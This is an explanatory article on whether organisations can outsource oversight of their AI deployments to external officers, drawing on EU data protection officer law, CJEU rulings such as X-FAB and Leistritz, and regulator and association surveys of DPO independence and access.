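# Can oversight of AI deployments be outsourced to external compliance officers?

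## What an external oversight officer is and why AI raises the question

An external oversight officer is an outsider whom an organisation contracts to keep an ongoing check on its conduct. European organisations have been able to appoint data protection officers this way since 2018. Some firms now offer the same arrangement for artificial intelligence (AI), with an outsourced officer who oversees how a client uses AI systems. The client is usually a deployer, an organisation that uses an AI system in its work, rather than the provider that develops or sells it.

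Suppose a mid-sized company recruits apprentices and graduates once a year and gets around 10,000 applications for 100 places. These figures come from an example in *Key findings* on automated recruitment, published by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator. An AI tool bought from a supplier gives every applicant a set of questions and scores the answers red, amber or green. A hiring manager sees the scores and decides who goes through. No one on staff knows how to check the tool, so the company is considering paying an outside firm to send an AI officer for a day or two each month.

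That officer would probably find problems. For *Recruitment rewired*, the 2026 report behind those findings, the ICO talked to more than 30 employers and concluded that many were likely relying on decisions that no human had meaningfully made. Most of the employers believed they were not. In one case study, in the chapter *Meaningful human involvement*, a manager trained to review every score read the applications rated green, looked at some of the amber ones and only glanced at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO counts those rejections as solely automated decisions, for which the law requires safeguards that such employers had mostly not put in place. The employers had volunteered to talk and the ICO did not audit them, so the findings don't show how common the problem is across the economy.

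### What overseeing a deployment involves

The work starts with a list of systems. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Standard for accountability* requires Australian government agencies to keep a register of their AI uses and name an accountable owner for each one, and US federal agencies update an inventory every year. Deciding what to list takes some judgement. The ICO does not count a yes/no question about the right to work as a decision, because the software is only enforcing a fixed rule, but it does count a suitability score as one when a manager follows it without thinking.

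The systems may later change, for example when the supplier updates the model, the personnel department raises the cut-off for a green score, or a manager starts using the tool for a job it was never tested on. The officer needs to hear of such changes beforehand and compare them with any existing risk assessment, which may be incomplete. Some employers in the ICO's study had not completed a full data protection impact assessment (the written analysis of risks to people that the law requires before high-risk uses of personal data) before they began, and many of the assessments the ICO read lacked the required minimum content.

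Sampling real decisions takes the most time. The company's log will show a human click behind every rejection, even if reviewers are rubber-stamping, so somebody has to read the files. Reading 300 randomly chosen rejected applications at five minutes each would take the officer 25 hours, or about three working days. If none of the 300 looks wrong, the true rate of bad rejections could still be as high as about 1% (with no errors found, the usual 95% upper bound is roughly three divided by the sample size), which would be 99 of 9,900 rejected applicants. A quicker check is how often a manager takes on someone whom the tool scored red. If that never happens over thousands of red scores, either the tool is remarkably good or managers are accepting its scores without really reviewing them. One employer in the ICO's *Fairness, bias and discrimination* did not track this number, though many others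 reported ongoing monitoring, in some cases with monthly bias reviews.

Some incidents require decisions before the officer's next visit. In audits of the developers of recruitment tools, the ICO (2024) found that some products let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics and that others guessed gender and ethnicity from a candidate's name. A company that discovers this in its own tool has to decide quickly whether to switch the tool off and which past applicants to reconsider. If applicants' data have also leaked, the company normally has 72 hours from learning of the breach to notify the regulator. An officer who visits once a month can help with these decisions only if the contract also lets the company call between visits.

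Finally, the officer reports to people who can act. US federal agencies must pause or stop any high-impact AI that falls short of the government's minimum requirements, as the law firm Hunton explains in *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies*. A private company's outside officer will rarely have the authority to pause or stop a system, and so has to persuade someone who does.

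### The data protection officer as a precedent

The closest large precedent is the data protection officer (DPO). The role is older than the current law: the EU's own institutions have had DPOs since 2002, and organisations in several member states appointed them voluntarily. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2016/679* (2016), better known as the General Data Protection Regulation or GDPR, then made the post compulsory for large classes of organisation from May 2018. (The UK kept an essentially equivalent law after leaving the EU.)

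A public authority must appoint a DPO, unless it is a court acting in its judicial role. So must any organisation whose core activities involve either regular and systematic monitoring of people on a large scale or large-scale use of sensitive data, such as health records or criminal convictions. The duty can fall on the controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, or on a processor that handles the data on its behalf. Any other organisation may appoint a DPO, and the same rules then apply.

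A DPO advises the organisation and its staff on their legal duties, monitors whether they comply, and deals with the supervisory authority, the country's public data protection regulator. The GDPR lets an organisation appoint either a member of staff or someone working under a service contract, which created a market for external DPOs. Buckley, Caulfield and Becker (2024), in *GDPR*, describe outsourcing the role as quite common among small and medium-sized firms. In May 2023 the IAPP, the privacy profession's association, put the number of organisations with registered DPOs at more than 700,000 in *GDPR at Five* (2023). The number of DPOs may be smaller, since one external DPO may be registered for many organisations.

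The hiring tool already falls within a DPO's remit because it uses applicants' personal data. An AI officer's remit is wider, covering systems that use no personal data and faults unrelated to privacy. More importantly, the GDPR forbids an organisation to instruct its DPO on how to do the job or to dismiss the DPO for doing it. No comparable statute protects an outsourced AI officer, so any protection must come from the contract. The DPO Centre's *Outsourced AI Officer Services*, a sales page for this kind of service, acknowledges that the EU's AI Act prescribes no such job title.

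Governments that have created their own AI officers have employed them in-house. The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) requires every federal agency to identify a Chief AI Officer. According to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*, these officials are supposed both to ensure compliance with AI policy and to champion the agency's AI strategy. That looks like a conflict of interest, which arises when an officer must judge their own decisions or has another duty or income that competes with the oversight duty. Employing an officer in-house therefore doesn't prevent such conflicts.

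### Adviser, officer, auditor and regulator

Four kinds of outsider might look at the hiring tool, and people mix them up. A law firm that answers the company's question about whether it may use the tool is an *adviser*. It sees what the client shows it, and its work ends when it has answered. The Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Data Protection Officers (‘DPOs’)* (2016) warn organisations not to call such a consultant a DPO, because the title carries duties and protections that the consultant lacks. European regulators wrote the guidelines before the GDPR took effect and still use them.

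An *officer* has a continuing mandate. The mandate of a data protection officer (DPO) covers every use the organisation makes of personal data, and the organisation must involve the DPO in all of them, even those on which it would prefer not to seek advice. When European regulators surveyed DPO appointments in 2023, a handful of respondents admitted having no DPO although the law required one. One excuse was that they outsourced the function as and when they thought it necessary. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) is the body in which the EU's regulators coordinate, and its *Designation and Position of Data Protection Officers* (2024) records this as a failure to appoint. Under that arrangement, the people whom the officer should be watching decide when to ask for advice.

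An *auditor* comes at intervals, tests against a fixed standard and issues a verdict. The GDPR's certification bodies do a version of this. They need official accreditation, and their certificates last up to three years, during which a supplier can update a hiring tool many times. Lastly, the *regulator* doesn't work under contract to the company, so the company can't choose or drop it. The regulator can investigate and punish, but it isn't there day to day, since one authority covers a whole country's employers.

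None of the four takes over the company's legal responsibility. The Article 29 Working Party states that DPOs are not personally responsible when an organisation breaks data protection law; the controller or processor is. Certification doesn't reduce that responsibility either. The ICO likewise holds organisations responsible for the algorithms they use on personal information, even if somebody else built them. If the tool wrongly rejects applicants, the company is responsible. It might recover some money from the outside firm for bad work, but that is a private matter between the two of them. The officer doesn't gain the power to decide either. A DPO can take an objection to the board, but the board may still go ahead.

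### Three tests of an officer

If the officer is not liable and does not make the decisions, the arrangement's value depends on what the officer can see, say and change.

*Access* is whether an officer learns of decisions in time and can reach the systems, records and people involved. A good sign at the recruiting company would be a dated message showing that the officer heard about a new cut-off score before it took effect. If the officer first learns that a tool exists from a rejected applicant's complaint, access has failed, even if the contract provides for it.

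*Independence* is whether an officer can reach and state a finding without instructions, reprisals or a stake in the result. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the data protection regulator for the EU's own institutions, holds in *Role of the Data Protection Officers in EU institutions* (2025) that a data protection officer's advice must not need anyone's prior approval. By that standard, it is a sign of independence if an adverse report reaches the board in the officer's own words, and a sign that independence is lacking if the head of personnel returns the draft with a softened conclusion.

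*Influence* is whether an officer's advice reaches the people who make decisions and changes what they do. Management can still disagree, but the Article 29 Working Party recommends that an organisation record its reasons for rejecting its data protection officer's advice. A record of changes made and refusals explained is decent evidence that somebody read the advice, while the same finding left unanswered in three successive reports is evidence that it went unread.

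An officer can pass some of these tests and fail others. For example, an outsider with full access to a company's systems and complete freedom to criticise may still write reports that nobody acts on.

### The arguments for and against hiring outside

Expertise is the most straightforward reason to outsource. The EDPS expects a DPO to understand risk analysis, information technology and algorithmic systems as well as the law, and few mid-sized companies employ one person who knows all of that. An outside firm can assign a lawyer and an engineer to the same client, and the Article 29 Working Party accepted that such a team may serve clients more efficiently, provided one named person is in charge. Cost is another reason. The EDPB regards service contracts as particularly useful for smaller organisations that can't afford a dedicated permanent employee.

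A less certain argument for external officers is that office politics affects them less, because they have no promotion to lose. An employee who tells the head of personnel that a tool she favours is unfair may have to work with her for another ten years, and can be punished without being dismissed, for example by a late or denied promotion. Part-time internal officers also have their other job to consider, and the EDPS notes a tension when their appraisal depends mainly on that job.

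However, an external officer has little time. The EDPS calculates that a part-time DPO inside an EU institution who spends 10% of their time on the role has about 20 working days a year for it, and that two network meetings, with travel, can take up eight of them. That leaves 12 days for everything else. The DPO Centre typically supplies its AI officers for one to several days a month, which at the low end is also 12 days a year. The sampling exercise described above would use a quarter of those days. Several regulators in the EDPB's survey also worried that external officers may take on too many clients, though they had similar worries about part-time staff. A company can at least ask how many clients its officer has and write a minimum number of days into the contract.

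Knowledge of the organisation is harder to buy. The EDPS warns that physical or organisational distance may hinder timely and well-informed advice, and it wants EU institutions to treat an external DPO as a second choice that they must be able to justify. Its view deserves some weight, but it isn't based on seeing external DPOs fail in those institutions. All 69 DPOs who replied to its 2023 survey of the institutions were members of staff.

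The EDPS worries that officers on fixed-term contracts may see a link between their advice and their renewal, and it has the same concern about outsourced DPOs. Employed officers also depend on the organization they oversee for money, usually for a larger share of their income than a firm with dozens of clients gets from any one of them. But a client tired of criticism can let a service contract expire, usually without giving a reason, which makes it very hard for the officer to prove why they lost the work.

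## What European law requires of a data protection officer on contract

Three articles of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) govern the DPO's post. Article 37 covers who must appoint a DPO and who may serve as one, Article 38 covers how the organisation must treat the DPO, and Article 39 sets out the DPO's tasks. Most of Article 38 binds the organisation, whose duties are the same when the DPO is an outsider. If the recruiting company forgets to tell its external DPO about a new hiring tool, the company, not the DPO, has broken the law.

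### Who may serve, and for how many clients

Article 37(6) of the GDPR allows a data protection officer to be a staff member or to work under a service contract, and the regulation attaches no extra conditions to the contract. The Article 29 Working Party's guidelines, last revised in April 2017, add some detail. The European Data Protection Board does not appear to have updated them since 2024, so that text is still current.

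The Working Party reads the GDPR as allowing the client to sign with an individual or a firm. If it signs with a firm, everyone there who does DPO work must personally meet the GDPR's requirements, including freedom from conflicts of interest. The contract should name a lead for each client and divide the tasks among the team. Suppose a lawyer leads for the recruiting company and an engineer reads the tool's logs. If the engineer configured the tool for the company last year, the firm needs to send a different engineer, even if the lawyer has no conflict of interest.

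An external DPO can meet the conditions on expertise and reachability fairly easily. Article 37(5) requires expert knowledge of data protection law and practice, which is what these firms sell. A corporate group may share one DPO who is "easily accessible from each establishment", and several public bodies may share one if their size and structure allow it. The Working Party takes "accessible" to mean that the public, the regulator and the organisation's own staff can all reach the officer, in the languages that the public and the regulator use. A hotline is enough, and the officer doesn't have to work on site, though the Working Party recommends that they be based in the EU.

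The GDPR sets no limit on how many unrelated clients one external DPO may take on. The main constraint is Article 38(2), which obliges each client to give its DPO the resources the job needs. An employee needs working hours and a budget, while an external DPO mostly needs a sufficient fee, since the fee determines the hours. A client that buys one day a month for work that needs five has arguably broken Article 38(2), even if the DPO's firm agreed to the contract. The Working Party suggests agreeing a percentage of time for the role and drawing up a work plan, and its advice about time covers both part-time employees and external DPOs who have other duties.

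### Hearing of decisions in time

Article 38(1) is much harder to satisfy with an external DPO. The organisation must involve its DPO "properly and in a timely manner" in every issue that concerns personal data. The Working Party's suggestions for doing so depend on the DPO being present often: regular invitations to meetings of senior and middle management, attendance wherever people take decisions that affect personal data, and prompt consultation after a breach. An external DPO with 12 days a year would use six of them by spending half a day a month at one management meeting. An employee also learns informally about issues that never reach an agenda.

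The EDPS has an easy remedy that also works for external DPOs, a "DPO consultation" checkbox on the form that starts every project. At the recruiting company, the personnel department would then have to fill in this form before changing the cut-off score, and the checkbox would remind it to consult the DPO. This only helps with changes that somebody recognises as a project, so it would miss an update that the supplier installs overnight.

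Article 38(2) also gives the DPO a right of access to personal data and processing operations. An external DPO needs user accounts for this, which the IT department has to create and maintain. The Working Party adds access to the personnel, legal, IT and security departments, whose staff have to make time for the DPO. If the supplier hosts the hiring tool, the DPO will in practice see only what the company can get from the supplier, so the company's contract with the supplier matters as much as its contract with the DPO.

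### Instructions, reporting and secrecy

Article 38(3) bans instructing a DPO. For example, according to the Working Party, an organisation can't tell its DPO what result to reach, how to investigate a complaint, whether to consult the regulator, or how to interpret the law. The ban is unusual for a service contract, where customers normally specify what they want and can refuse work they don't like.

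Article 39 also limits how far the contract can narrow the job, because it sets minimum tasks. These include general advice, monitoring, advice on impact assessments and acting as the regulator's contact point. A client may add tasks, but it can't hire a DPO who only answers questions. Article 39(2) requires DPOs to take account of risk, which helps those short of time because the Working Party interprets it as permission to concentrate on the riskiest processing.

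The DPO must report directly to the highest level of management. An outsider can do this about as well as an employee, for example in an annual report to the board. The Working Party also wants a DPO who disagrees with a decision to be able to tell top management and the people making the decision. A more likely weakness is who manages the contract. If the head of personnel approves the invoices and recommends whether to renew, she has power over the officer even though the officer reports to the board.

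Article 38(5) binds the DPO to secrecy, but according to the Working Party, the DPO may still contact the regulator for advice. A standard non-disclosure agreement might not include this exception, so an external DPO would be wise to get it in writing. An outsourced AI officer has more reason to ask for one, since no statute provides for that officer to contact a regulator.

### X-FAB Dresden and the test for conflicting duties

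Article 38(6) lets a DPO have other duties as long as they don't result in a conflict of interest. The leading case is *X-FAB Dresden GmbH & Co. KG v FC* (2023), decided by the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). FC had worked for X-FAB since 1993 and chaired its works council, the body that represents employees. In June 2015 X-FAB, its parent company and the parent's other German subsidiaries each appointed him as their DPO, to give the whole group the same level of data protection.

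In December 2017 the companies removed FC as DPO with immediate effect, at the request of the data protection regulator for the state of Thuringia. They dismissed him again as a precaution in May 2018, after the GDPR had begun to apply. FC sued to keep the post at X-FAB, and the company argued that nobody could be both DPO and chair of the works council. Two German courts sided with FC. The Federal Labour Court then asked the CJEU what counts as a conflict of interests.

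Article 38(6) expressly allows a DPO to have other duties, so the CJEU reasoned that a second role is not a conflict in itself. But an organisation can't give its DPO duties that could impair the DPO's work. In particular, the DPO can't determine the objectives and methods of processing personal data, or the "purposes and means" in the Working Party's phrase, because the DPO has to review those choices independently and can't do so if they made them.

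Whether a particular role creates a conflict of interest depends on how the organisation is structured, which rules apply to it and what its internal policies are. The CJEU therefore left FC's case to the German court. This was reasonable because job titles are a poor guide to who decides what. The chair of one works council might decide what data it collects about staff and why, while the chair of another only runs the meetings.

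The Working Party's rule of thumb is that chief executives and heads of marketing, personnel or IT are likely to have a conflict of interest, as are people lower down who take the same kinds of decision. An external DPO normally holds none of these posts, which is an advantage, but the other services the DPO's firm provides can still create a conflict. If a consultant at the firm helped the recruiting company choose which answers the hiring tool should reward, the firm helped decide the methods of processing. It is unclear whether that creates a conflict for a colleague who serves as DPO, because the Working Party's condition applies only to members of the firm who carry out DPO functions.

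Impact assessments probably cause problems more often. The organisation is responsible for carrying them out, and the DPO advises on them and checks them. A company with no expertise of its own will be tempted to have its external DPO write the whole document, which leaves the DPO checking their own work.

The Working Party gives one example specifically about external DPOs. It warns that a conflict of interests may arise if the client asks the DPO to represent it in court in a data protection case, which could easily happen when the DPO is a law firm. A litigator doesn't determine the purposes of processing, so the problem falls under the CJEU's broader test, which covers duties that could impair the DPO's work. The EDPS goes further for EU institutions. It rules out the DPO representing them before the EU courts in any data protection case, even one in which the DPO had no earlier part,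 because litigating for the institution would compromise the DPO's general impartiality. The stricter view is more convincing, because a lawyer who has assured a judge that a hiring tool is lawful will find it hard to tell the board later that it isn't.

Article 38(6) and the X-FAB test both concern what else the DPO does, and neither deals directly with money. An external DPO who gets half of their income from one client is clearly under pressure to please that client, but doesn't obviously have a conflict of interest in this legal sense.

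### Leistritz and protection against dismissal

Article 38(3) also bans dismissing or penalising a DPO for doing the job, and the Working Party counts even a threat as a penalty. Dismissal for other reasons, such as theft or harassment, remains lawful.

The CJEU's *Case C‑534/20* (2022), known as Leistritz after the employer, settled how this ban relates to national employment law. The case summary *CJEU, judgment of 22 June 2022, C-534/20, Leistritz* explains that German law, but not the GDPR, required the company to appoint a DPO, and that the company dismissed the officer with ordinary notice. German law allows an employer to dismiss such an officer only for just cause, meaning facts serious enough that nobody could reasonably expect the employer to see out the notice period. The CJEU had to decide whether a country may protect DPOs even against dismissals unrelated to their work.

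The CJEU decided that national law may give a data protection officer (DPO) more protection from dismissal than the GDPR does, so long as organisations can still remove a DPO who lacks the necessary skills or doesn't do the job properly. The GDPR itself bans only dismissals connected with the DPO's tasks, because it aims to keep the DPO independent, not to regulate employment in general. In X-FAB the court applied the same reasoning to a DPO with a conflict of interest, since keeping such a person in post would defeat the purpose of having an independent officer.

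Protection against dismissal therefore varies from country to country. In December 2025 the EFTA Court, which interprets these rules for Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, ruled in *Rainer Silbernagl v Universität Liechtenstein* (2025), a case about a DPO whom the university had employed for an indefinite period (European Commission, 2025). According to *Rules on termination of employment with a DPO need to be clarified* (2026), by Poland's data protection authority, UODO, the ruling means that a country may require just cause for ending a DPO's employment, or may let employers end it without just cause, provided that the DPO's work is not the reason.

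Poland itself has no rules beyond the GDPR's single sentence, and the authority's president wants specific ones because that sentence is hard to interpret. Belgian law sets no specific compensation either. According to the legal directory Chambers, the Brussels Labour Court awarded a dismissed DPO three months' salary, which was all the employee had asked for. A company determined to remove its DPO could accept that cost.

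### When the officer is a contractor

The Leistritz and X-FAB cases both concerned employees, but the CJEU made clear that the ban on dismissal also applies to a data protection officer on a service contract. A client therefore breaks the law if it cancels the contract early because of a critical report.

The Working Party wants the protection to extend to individuals within an outside firm, so that none of them is unfairly dismissed for doing DPO work. The legal basis for this is weaker, because Article 38(3) binds "the controller or the processor", while the power to dismiss or reassign a consultant usually belongs to the consultant's own employer. If the client complains that its DPO is difficult and the firm sends someone else, the client can say that it has not dismissed anyone.

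Contractors get only part of the extra protection that national law gives DPOs. German law, as the CJEU quotes it, lets an organisation remove a DPO only for just cause, and the wording does not exclude external DPOs. It also forbids the organisation to end the DPO's employment without just cause during the appointment and for a year afterwards, but this does not protect an external DPO, who is not employed by the client. At private companies, both rules apply only where the law required the appointment.

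Expiry is a bigger gap, because a client can let a 12-month contract run out without dismissing the DPO or showing cause. The CJEU did not have to decide in either case whether letting a contract lapse can be a penalty. An external DPO could try to argue that it can. The CJEU reads the ban as covering any decision that ends a DPO's duties and thereby puts the DPO at a disadvantage or amounts to a penalty, and refusing to renew because of an unwelcome report looks a lot like such a decision. The client would answer that it did not end the DPO's duties and that the agreed term ran out.

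The EDPS bases its concern about contract renewals on the ban on instructing a DPO, which in its view also covers indirect pressure. That reading is sensible but gives an external DPO no obvious way to recover a lost contract.

The Working Party notes that the GDPR doesn't specify how or when an organisation may replace its DPO. It expects DPOs with more stable contracts to act more independently and would welcome efforts to provide such contracts, but it sets no minimum term.

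### Why EU institutions must look to their own staff first

The separate law that covers the EU's own institutions, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2018/1725* (2018), does set a minimum term. Their DPOs serve for three to five years, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) recommends five. An institution may dismiss a DPO only if the officer no longer meets the conditions for the job and the EDPS consents. In February 2026 the EDPS (2026) announced formal rules on how it gives that consent. Its *Decision 55/2025 of the European Data Protection Supervisor* (2025) sets out the results of its inquiry into the European Defence Agency, whose chief executive had dismissed the agency's DPO.

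Under the same law, the DPO is normally a member of staff. An institution may use a service contract instead, taking its size into account, but only if it does not share a DPO with another institution. Europol, Eurojust (the agency for cooperation between prosecutors) and the European Public Prosecutor's Office may not use a service contract. The EDPS also infers from the words "his or her tasks" that the contractor must be an individual, not a firm.

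The EDPS is cautious about contracted DPOs because it fears that their distance from the institution will delay or weaken their advice, and because confidentiality may be harder to guarantee with a contractor. It also expects a DPO to know the institution's mandate, managers, staff and data processing in depth. The GDPR's preamble is more permissive, and under it DPOs should be able to work independently "whether or not they are an employee".

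These reasons are largely compatible. The EDPS is mostly worried about access, while the preamble is about independence, and an external DPO could easily have more of one and less of the other. Having a DPO on staff doesn't guarantee that they have time for the job either. Only 19 of the 69 DPOs who answered the EDPS's 2023 survey did it full-time.

### Reform of the duty to appoint

Germany has long required more organisations to appoint a DPO than the GDPR does. A private company there must normally appoint one if at least 20 of its people constantly work on automated data processing, according to *Designation of the Data Protection Officer*, a guide to the German rules. The threshold was ten until November 2019. A company of any size also needs a DPO if its processing requires an impact assessment, so the recruiting company would probably need one if it were in Germany.

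That extra duty may not last. In July, Dachwitz (2026) reported in *Schwarz-Rot will 99 Prozent der deutschen Unternehmen vom Datenschutz ausnehmen* that Germany's governing coalition planned blanket exemptions from data protection rules for small and medium-sized companies. According to the headline of de lege data's *Bürokratieabbau per Hintertür* (2026), published on a German data protection blog in December, the interior ministry is striking out the duty to appoint a DPO.

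If Germany repealed its own requirement to appoint a DPO, companies in Leistritz's position, which need one only because of German law, could do without one. Organisations that Article 37 of the GDPR obliges to appoint a DPO would still need one, because Germany can't repeal that article by itself. If a company in Leistritz's position kept its DPO voluntarily, the GDPR's ban on dismissing the officer for doing the job would still apply. The stronger German rule on just cause would not, because at private companies it covers only compulsory appointments.

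The EU's proposed Digital Omnibus would amend several parts of the GDPR but appears to leave the duty to appoint a DPO unchanged. It could still reduce what DPOs oversee. Austria's data protection regulator, the DSB (2025), lists a change to the definition of personal data among the main proposals. Under this change, information about a person would not be personal data for an organisation that cannot identify that person. A supplier that improves its hiring tool using old applications with the names removed might then be handling no personal data, and its DPO would have no legal right to be told about it.

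## What two large surveys of data protection officers found

European law entitles a data protection officer (DPO) to learn of decisions early, to work without instructions and to report to top management. In 2023, regulators asked how often organisations respect these rights, and in 2024 a confederation of DPO associations asked similar questions. Both surveys combined internal and external officers, and about 70% were internal, so the results describe DPOs in general better than external ones.

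### Who answered the regulators

The EDPB coordinated the 2023 survey, in which 25 data protection authorities took part. Nearly all of them used a common questionnaire, which went to 42,875 organisations and 19,087 DPOs. Organisations returned 15,108 completed replies, and DPOs returned only 2,382.

About six in seven answers on how employers treat their DPOs came from the employers. The EDPB accepts that organisations may have described this treatment more favourably than their DPOs would have, and its charts are consistent with that. On average, 60.7% of organisations said they followed their DPO's opinions very well, while 47.3% of DPOs said the same of their organisations. Similarly, 54.7% of organisations but only 39.5% of DPOs said the DPO had enough information all the time. These gaps don't show exactly how much organisations overstated, because most authorities contacted either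 organisations or DPOs, so the two sets of answers come largely from different countries.

Fear of the regulator may have had a similar effect. Some authorities questioned a few organisations in formal investigations, while others ran mass surveys. The EDPB notes that answers about compliance were generally more positive in the formal investigations. In the appendix *National Reports on the CEF DPO*, Austria's authority reports that it questioned eleven banks and found no significant problems. Croatia's got replies from about 3,000 respondents, 35% of whom said that the DPO took instructions on how to do the job. Austrian banks may treat their DPOs better than Croatian organisations do, but an organisation under formal investigation also has a strong reason to say that it complies.

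The EDPB called the results encouraging in its announcement, *Coordinated Enforcement Action, Designation and Position of Data Protection Officers* (2024). It reported that most DPOs believed they had the means to do their job and that organisations followed their opinions quite well. It presented these findings as the views of DPOs, although most of the replies came from organisations.

The EDPB calculated a percentage for each authority and then took the mean or median of those percentages, so each authority counts equally, even though one processed 10 replies and another 10,257. One reply in the smallest sample therefore weighs as much as about a thousand in the largest. This keeps large countries from dominating the results, but the results are not shares of all European DPOs. For example, the median for DPOs who work full-time in the role is 45.82%, meaning that the figure was lower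 for half of the authorities and higher for the other half. Individual authorities' results ranged from 8.3% to 83.3%.

### The associations' own survey

*In the DPO's Own Words*, by Gaullier, Gilligan and colleagues, presents the 2024 survey, which the polling firm OpinionWay carried out for the Confederation of European Data Protection Organisations (CEDPO). OpinionWay questioned DPOs and other people responsible for privacy, not their employers. It promised them anonymity, reused many of the EDPB's questions and added some about pressure from management. The 1,120 respondents answered online between 30 April and 21 May.

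German DPOs made up 42% of the sample and French DPOs 36%, so the totals depend heavily on those two countries, which differ a lot. In Germany, 94% of respondents could freely contact the board or senior management, compared with 73% in France. The respondents were also volunteers, and about half belonged to a CEDPO affiliate or worked for an organisation that did. DPOs with a grievance may have been more willing to complete a 60-question survey that took half an hour, and CEDPO planned to use the results when representing DPOs to regulators and legislators. Its survey is therefore likely to overstate problems, while the EDPB's is likely to understate them, so any shortfall that both found is probably real.

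| | EDPB, 2023 (median of national results) | Gaullier and colleagues, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation involves the DPO all the time | 22.54% | 15% |
| DPO always has enough information | 41.92% | 36% |
| DPO receives instructions | 13.82% | 18% |
| DPO drafts or carries out impact assessments | 32.88% | 57% |
| DPO reports to top management once or twice a year | 45.64% | 52% |
| Organisation follows advice "very well" (EDPB) or "always" (CEDPO) | 53.86% | 36% |
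| Organisation always records its reasons for rejecting advice | 34.59% | 30% |

### How common external officers are

In the survey by Gaullier and colleagues, 28% of respondents were external data protection officers (DPOs). The share was 46% in organisations with fewer than 500 staff and 12% in larger ones, which fits the cost argument for outsourcing. Private organisations used external DPOs more than public ones (33% against 17%), and the finance sector used them most (40%).

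The EDPB found that 70% of DPOs were on the staff of the organisations contacted, which leaves about 30% who were not. This is close to CEDPO's 28%, but the EDPB surveyed organisations and CEDPO surveyed DPOs. An external DPO with 50 clients can appear 50 times in a survey of organisations but only once in a survey of DPOs. If 50 organisations each have a DPO on staff and another 50 share one external DPO, a survey of the organisations would find that half use an external DPO, while a survey of the DPOs would find that only one in 51 is external. CEDPO's 28% therefore probably understates the share of organisations that outsource the role.

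The EDPB's 70% may also be misleading because it is a mean of national percentages. In Spain, 86% of respondents were not staff members, according to the *National Reports on the CEF DPO*. One authority processed 10,257 of the 17,490 replies. The EDPB does not name it, but Spain's is the most likely candidate because Spain is the largest country whose authority contacted every registered DPO. If so, external DPOs in Spain would account for about half of all replies.

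### Access

Only 15% of the respondents to Gaullier and colleagues' survey were involved in their organisation's data protection issues all the time, and 35% were involved less than half the time. The figure for constant involvement was somewhat higher in the regulators' survey. But the EDPB points out that its question did not define "handling or solving" an issue, so some respondents may have counted work that a DPO should leave to the organisation.

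Some organisations do much worse than average. According to the *National Reports on the CEF DPO*, only three of the 14 Czech ministries that replied involved their DPO in every data protection matter, and one involved its DPO in less than 5% of them.

Organisations often have a rule requiring them to consult their DPO but don't always follow it. In the survey by Gaullier and colleagues, 57% of DPOs reported that internal procedures required their organisation to consult them in every process relevant to personal data, almost four times the share who were involved all the time. The recruiting company could easily write such a rule into its contract with an outside officer. It would also need to check that staff follow the rule, for instance by comparing the dates when the tool's settings changed with the dates when the officer heard about the changes.

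DPOs often lack information as well. In the same survey, 36% always had enough to do their job, 53% sometimes did, 9% rarely did and 1% never did. A summary slide lists 98% as having sufficient information, but that includes the 9% who rarely had it.

Twenty-four percent of respondents had faced restrictions on access and communication. This figure appears to be a subtotal of several more specific complaints. For example, 11% had been unable to meet operational staff to get details they needed, 5% said staff could not freely contact them, and 2% had been forbidden to ask a processor's DPO for information. Being barred from asking a processor's DPO is rare but would be serious for the recruiting company's officer, since the supplier's DPO may be the person who knows what data the hiring tool uses.

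Systems already in use get less attention than new ones. The French regulator, CNIL, investigated fifteen organisations and reported in the *National Reports on the CEF DPO* that organisations very rarely set out how their DPO can audit existing processing, including how to access the databases. Hungary's regulator found that most DPOs had either not carried out an internal compliance audit since their appointment or not documented one. An officer who wants to read 300 rejected applications would need access to the databases, and many DPOs seem never to have tested whether they have it.

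### Time and the number of clients

Even a DPO with full access needs time to use it. In the EDPB's survey, more than half of DPOs in the typical country had other work, and a median of 33.97% served several organisations. In Gaullier and colleagues' survey, 45% of DPOs served a group of companies or several public bodies, and 42% had no one to help them. Of the DPOs with some support, 55% thought their resources were insufficient. Gaullier and colleagues did not put this question to DPOs who worked entirely alone, so the survey probably understates the shortage.

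In Croatia, 31% of respondents reported that the DPO could spend less than 5% of working time on the role. That is less than about ten days a year, while an outside officer who comes for one day a month has 12. An outsourced officer has far less time than a full-time employee, but the realistic alternative in a smaller organisation is often an employee who has even less time for the role.

Some evidence supports the regulators' concern that external DPOs take on too many clients. In the *National Reports on the CEF DPO*, Hungary's authority reported that some DPOs served more than 100 organisations. Someone who works 220 days a year and has 100 clients can give each just over two days, unless colleagues do part of the work. Cyprus's authority suggested that a DPO firm should assign a dedicated person to each client. CNIL noticed that a lack of time was more common among DPOs shared by several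 organisations. However, these include internal DPOs who serve a corporate group, and fifteen organisations are too few to estimate the size of the difference.

In August 2023, Belgium's data protection regulator ruled that 120 hours a year was too little time for a municipality to give its external DPO, considering how many people's data it processed. That is 15 working days, more than an AI officer on the smallest monthly contract would get. The ruling doesn't set a general minimum, since a municipality probably handles more kinds of personal data than one hiring tool does, but it shows that a regulator may hold the client responsible for buying too few hours.

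### Independence

A noticeable minority of organisations instruct their DPOs on how to do the job, although the law forbids it. According to the EDPB, more than 20% of respondents in each of eight countries reported such instructions. In the survey by Gaullier and colleagues, 18% of DPOs had received instructions from management on how to handle a case and what result to reach.

Reported punishment is much rarer. In the EDPB's survey, between 0% and 4.35% of respondents in each country said the organisation had dismissed or penalised its DPO for doing the job. The highest figure appears to come from the EU's own institutions, where three of 69 DPOs reported it. These institutions can't dismiss a DPO without the EDPS's consent, so even strong legal protection does not seem to have prevented all retaliation. In CEDPO's survey, 6% of DPOs had suffered a penalty, such as losing a benefit or promotion.

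These figures are probably too low, because people who have lost the post are unlikely to answer a survey of DPOs. The undercount may be worse for external DPOs, since a client can let the contract expire, and perhaps neither side would count that as a dismissal.

Fear of punishment is also more common than punishment itself. According to Gaullier and colleagues, 20% of DPOs had worried about their future in the organisation because of something they did as DPO, and 18% had feared a bad reaction or a sanction from management. A DPO who expects trouble may soften a report, leaving management with no reason to punish them.

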